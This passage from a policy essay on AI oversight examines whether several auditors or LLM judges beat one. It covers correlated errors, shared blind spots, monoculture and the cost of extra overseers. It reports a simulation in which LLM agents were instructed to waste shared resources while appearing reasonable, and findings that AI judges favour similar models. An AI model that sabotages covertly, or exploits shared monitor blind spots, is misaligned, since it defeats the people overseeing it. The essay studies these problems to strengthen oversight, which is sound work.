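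The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit board that decides who may audit public companies in the United States, investigates auditors and fines them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The Act still let companies choose and pay their auditors, and it didn't require companies to rotate them, although three former heads of the securities regulator had supported compulsory rotation. Gujarat already required rotation and could disqualify auditors before the experiment, but false reporting was still widespread. An overseer can punish only the false reports it discovers, so it needs to repeat some of the auditors' measurements.

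Legal protection, often called a safe harbour, would let researchers test a system in good faith without the company suing them. This matters most where the company would otherwise refuse permission, as X did by forbidding scraping in its terms. Brundage and colleagues would protect only researchers who follow established practices, to keep out people who merely claim to be researchers. These practices should include testing copies where possible, since a researcher who submits 141 fake comments to a live consultation could distort it as badly as the developer would.

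A city council can't run most of this alone, but councils that use the same summariser could share the cost. If 50 councils each paid £2,000 into a pool, the £100,000 would cover ten audits at £9,000 each and back-checks on two of them at £5,000 each. Only one council in five would get an audit in a given year, but if the supplier doesn't know in advance which ones, it has a reason to make the system work properly in all 50.

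## Whether several different overseers do better than one

Fifty councils that share a summariser can afford to hire several auditors between them. But each extra auditor is worth the fee only if they find faults that the others missed. Supporters of institutional diversity expect this to happen, and their argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker can fool or capture any single overseer.
2. Overseers with different funding, methods, access and appointment fail in different ways.
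3. An attacker therefore has to defeat several overseers at once, which is harder and more expensive.

False reports in Gujarat and inflated bond ratings are good evidence that a single overseer can fail. The case for using several different overseers also depends on their failing in different ways, which is much less clear.

### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose three auditors each find 60% of the flaws in a system. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss a given flaw with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so together they find 93.6%.

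Now suppose that 20% of the flaws lie in a blind spot common to all three auditors, and each auditor finds 75% of the rest. Each still finds 60% overall, so their individual records look the same as before. But together they find only 78.8%, and adding more auditors with the same blind spot can't raise the total above 80%.

| Auditors | Found if misses are unrelated | Found with a 20% blind spot |
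| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 80% |

In the bus depot example, the supplier's software might silently drop every comment that arrives as a scanned handwritten letter. Three auditors who all start from the comments in the database will miss this, however carefully they work. A reporter who asks pensioners whether the city recorded their letters might find the problem in an afternoon.

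Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the same reasoning to AI auditors, using a model that engineers developed for backup systems. If every auditor misses a share γ of the flaws, and each misses any other flaw with probability *q*, then the share that escapes *k* auditors is

γ + (1 − γ) × *q*^*k*

Hiring more auditors shrinks only the second term. In the example, adding a fourth auditor with the same blind spot raises the share of flaws found from 78.8% to 79.7%. Suppose a newspaper is added instead, which finds 30% of flaws, half the auditor's rate, but is as likely to find those in the blind spot as any others. The share then rises to 85.1%, a gain about seven times as large.

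### Programs and models that fail together

Software engineers once hoped to get reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program. As Ghanem and Al-Bander recount, Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 independently written versions, which failed together far more often than expected by chance. People with similar training tend to make similar mistakes on the same hard cases, even when they work separately.

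*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the programmers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that the 48 programs, written by five coding agents running 23 models, also shared many failures. Combining several versions still improved reliability on average, though the shared failures made the improvement smaller.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, which have no publicly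 stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A city that buys its checking tools from two companies may therefore get much less variety than it expects.

A standard formula converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. A panel of any size with the same correlation would be equivalent to at most 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. However, Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included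 many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judge had to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Equivalent independent judges | Majority correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
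| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Five small open models | 5 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding five weak models to the six strong ones used as judges doubled the amount of independent evidence, but the three best judges were slightly more accurate than all eleven. On a second dataset about safety, the strong models lost most of their advantage, and all eleven did better than the best three (71.3% against 68.0%). Variety seems to help most when no judge is clearly better than the rest.

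People may share fewer errors with one another than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from other research, so people and models were not compared on the same questions. The difference is still a reason to include people in any panel of overseers.

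### Whether the questions are just hard

Models might also fail on the same questions because some questions are difficult for everyone. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, and each model gets 95% of them right, while the other half are hard and each gets 45% right. Two models that answer independently will both get about 15% of the questions wrong. Multiplying their overall error rates (30% × 30%) would predict only 9%, so an analyst who ignored difficulty would wrongly conclude that the models had something in common.

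Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used and adjusted for how hard each question was. Most of the correlations between models' errors shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. But when the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the same adjustment made those models look unrelated. The method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so it treats a mistake that they all make as a sign of a hard question. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data can't settle whether models make the same mistakes because they are alike or because some questions are hard.

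Two later results suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and it explained only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. Hossain and colleagues measured it by how often the small open models failed, and the correlation among the strong models barely changed. Both measures could miss questions that are hard for strong models but not for weaker ones or for people.

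A flaw that every auditor misses harms the city equally whatever the cause, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. If the auditors share a faulty tool, the city should give some of them a different one. If the flaw is hard for anyone to see in the comments, another tool won't help much, and the city needs different evidence, such as a survey of residents.

### Voting and raising the alarm

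The 93.6% figure applies only if one auditor is enough to expose a flaw. A panel of AI judges usually decides by majority vote, and shared errors reduce accuracy far more under that rule. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model (90.5%). The same thing happened in Kohli's main test, where at least one judge was right on 94.9% of items and the majority on 72%.

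A panel that only votes can't benefit from having one correct member, because it has no way to tell which member is correct. But if one auditor can prove that 141 comments came from the same desk, it doesn't matter that two colleagues noticed nothing. A city should therefore ask its overseers for evidence that others can check, as well as a verdict.

If any overseer can raise the alarm, false alarms also become more common. If each of three auditors wrongly reports a flaw in 10% of sound systems, and they do so independently, 27% of sound systems will get at least one false report. That rate is tolerable if a report leads to an inquiry, but not if it automatically cancels a consultation.

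AI judges can also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), one of Alibaba's Qwen models graded two other models. It rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a model from Meta as 67% correct, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Meta model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The judges' preference for similar models persisted after the researchers controlled for accuracy, and it wasn't limited to models from the same family. If the city's summariser and its AI checker make similar mistakes, the checker will tend to approve summaries that contain those mistakes.

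Buyers could try to choose models that differ in practice. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how many patterns the writing of 38 models shared by measuring how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Pairs whose writing shared fewer patterns also made fewer of the same mistakes on other tests. But the association was weak (−0.216 on a scale from −1 to 1), and the mistakes of even the most different pairs overlapped more than chance would predict.

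### When everyone buys the best tool

Overseers can become less varied without anyone intending it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the next name on the same list, including any mistakes in it. If the firms rank candidates separately, the second firm chooses from a fresh ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, both firms will choose the algorithm even though both would on average hire better people if neither used it.

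The loss from monoculture may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on it in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Auditors could face a similar problem. Suppose two auditors each find 60% of flaws with their own methods, and 84% together. A new AI tool finds 70%. If one auditor switches to the tool, they find 88% together. If both switch and rely on it completely, they find the same 70%. In practice they would find more than that, because two people using the same tool still follow up different leads. An auditor whose clients judge it on its own record will want the tool even if the other auditor already uses it, so whoever hires them needs to make sure that at least one works differently.

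Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading every audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades is the overall grade. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 if it uses the supplier's model to check the system's account of its own work. The checklist is useful for a council comparing bids. The numbers need more caution, because Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the parameters instead of measuring them, and nobody has shown that a 1 for control is as bad as a 1 for shared components.

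### Saboteurs in a simulated democracy

Researchers have also tried to test institutions against sabotage by simulating them. In one early experiment, ten language-model agents invested shared resources over 30 rounds, with noisy prediction markets as hints about which investments would pay off. The researchers compared direct democracy, where every agent voted, with representative democracy, where agents elected decision-makers, and liquid democracy, where agents could delegate their votes according to performance. The share of agents instructed to waste the group's resources while appearing reasonable ranged from 0% to 90%.

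The groups broke down only when there were very many saboteurs, but they may have survived because they were hardly under attack. The saboteurs kept drifting towards cooperation despite their instructions. If nine of the ten agents are meant to be saboteurs, but each votes for a harmful option in only half the rounds, there are on average 4.5 hostile votes per round, which is less than a majority.

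The published account is preliminary, and the researchers planned a paper with the full protocols and prompts. The experiment also tested one voting system at a time, so it can't show whether several overseers do better than one. A more relevant test would compare groups that have one auditor with groups that have three auditors with different information, and count how often the saboteurs voted for harmful options.

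### Many centres of oversight

The strongest real-world case for many overseers comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on polycentric governance, in which several bodies make decisions independently but take account of one another. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without a central regulator or a private owner. In the ones that lasted, the monitors were users themselves or answered to the users, and larger systems had several layers of organisation.

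Her earlier research on American police forces found that small local departments often matched or outperformed large ones at everyday work such as patrols, while crime laboratories benefited from larger scale. AI oversight could be split the same way, with a national body running expensive technical tests and local groups looking for errors that only residents would recognise.

The comparison is limited because residents can't see how a model sorted 5,000 comments, whereas farmers can see when a neighbour takes too much water. Each resident also loses too little to investigate, as Stigler argued about regulation in general, while a farmer who does nothing loses part of his harvest. The city could make checking easier by letting everyone who commented look up which proposal the model matched to their comment. If only 2% of them looked, that would still be 100 checks by people who know what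 they meant.

The European Commission, a paid auditor, and outside researchers and campaign groups already oversee X. Their different methods can produce different results. AI Forensics, for example, found political ad targeting that BDO's check of the menu hadn't revealed. But the auditor, the researchers and the Commission all depend partly on records that X supplies. If an ad were missing from those records, all three might overlook it, and a volunteer who recorded the ads on her own phone could be the only person to notice.

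Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory" to address AI persona swarms. Its members would be universities, nongovernmental organisations and multilateral institutions, which would pool narrowly defined, privacy-preserving data and reports from journalists, civil society groups and whistleblowers. Approved researchers could analyse data in a secure environment, and an impartial international body could investigate severe cross-border incidents. The observatory would publish verified reports and leave penalties to national or regional regulators.

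Combining technical signals with whistleblowers' reports is sensible because the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason. The observatory would also standardise evidence, which would make it easier to compare incidents in different countries. But every member could then miss a campaign that doesn't fit the standard definition, so members should keep some methods of their own.

In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and later OpenAI's o1. The tests focused mainly on areas such as biology, cyberattacks and software development, rather than elections. Both institutes also relied on the companies' cooperation, so involving a second government did not add an independent source of access.

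### What extra overseers cost

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) claims only that diversity among overseers makes it harder for failures to go unnoticed and makes coordinated failures require more resources, without preventing either. For instance, the developer who can win the city's ranking with £423 of fake comments still can't buy a place in a random sample of residents.

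This advantage disappears if the supplier can choose whose opinion counts. Suppose each of three overseers has an independent 20% chance of being lenient. The chance that all three are lenient is 0.8%, but the chance that at least one is lenient is 49%. If the supplier needs a certificate from only one of them, it benefits from having more overseers. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop AI companies from shopping for favourable auditors. The city could also require the supplier to publish every verdict and answer every adverse finding, so that it can't use one favourable report to dismiss the others.

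Several overseers may also each assume that another is doing the work. If three auditors relax and their detection rates fall from 60% to 30%, together they find 66% of flaws even when their misses are unrelated, hardly more than the 60% that one careful auditor would find. Something like this has happened under the Digital Services Act, where BDO left ten of X's obligations untested because the Commission was already investigating them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found that more than two thirds of the audits it covered split the evaluation between several parties, and that most had no external auditor. Most of those audits were only proposals, so the review doesn't establish that splitting the work does harm. A simple precaution is to name, for each obligation, one body that must test it regardless of who else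 is looking at it, and to recheck some of that body's results.

Duplicated work is harder to avoid, because some of it is useful. Gujarat's back-checks caught false reports because they duplicated earlier work. Making a supplier's engineers explain the same database to four different teams is less useful. Overseers could share the explanation and most of the data if each also collected a small sample independently. In the bus depot example, 50 letters gathered directly from residents would probably reveal that the software was dropping handwritten comments.

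Finally, every overseer with access to secrets might leak them. If each has a 2% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak among five overseers is nearly 10%. A leak could expose residents' names or a company's trade secrets, or let the supplier prepare for the auditors' test questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises. Some of the other overseers don't need that access. A newspaper, for example, can check published summaries against residents' own copies of their comments without seeing the model, and it is less likely to share a blind spot with the auditors who do see it.
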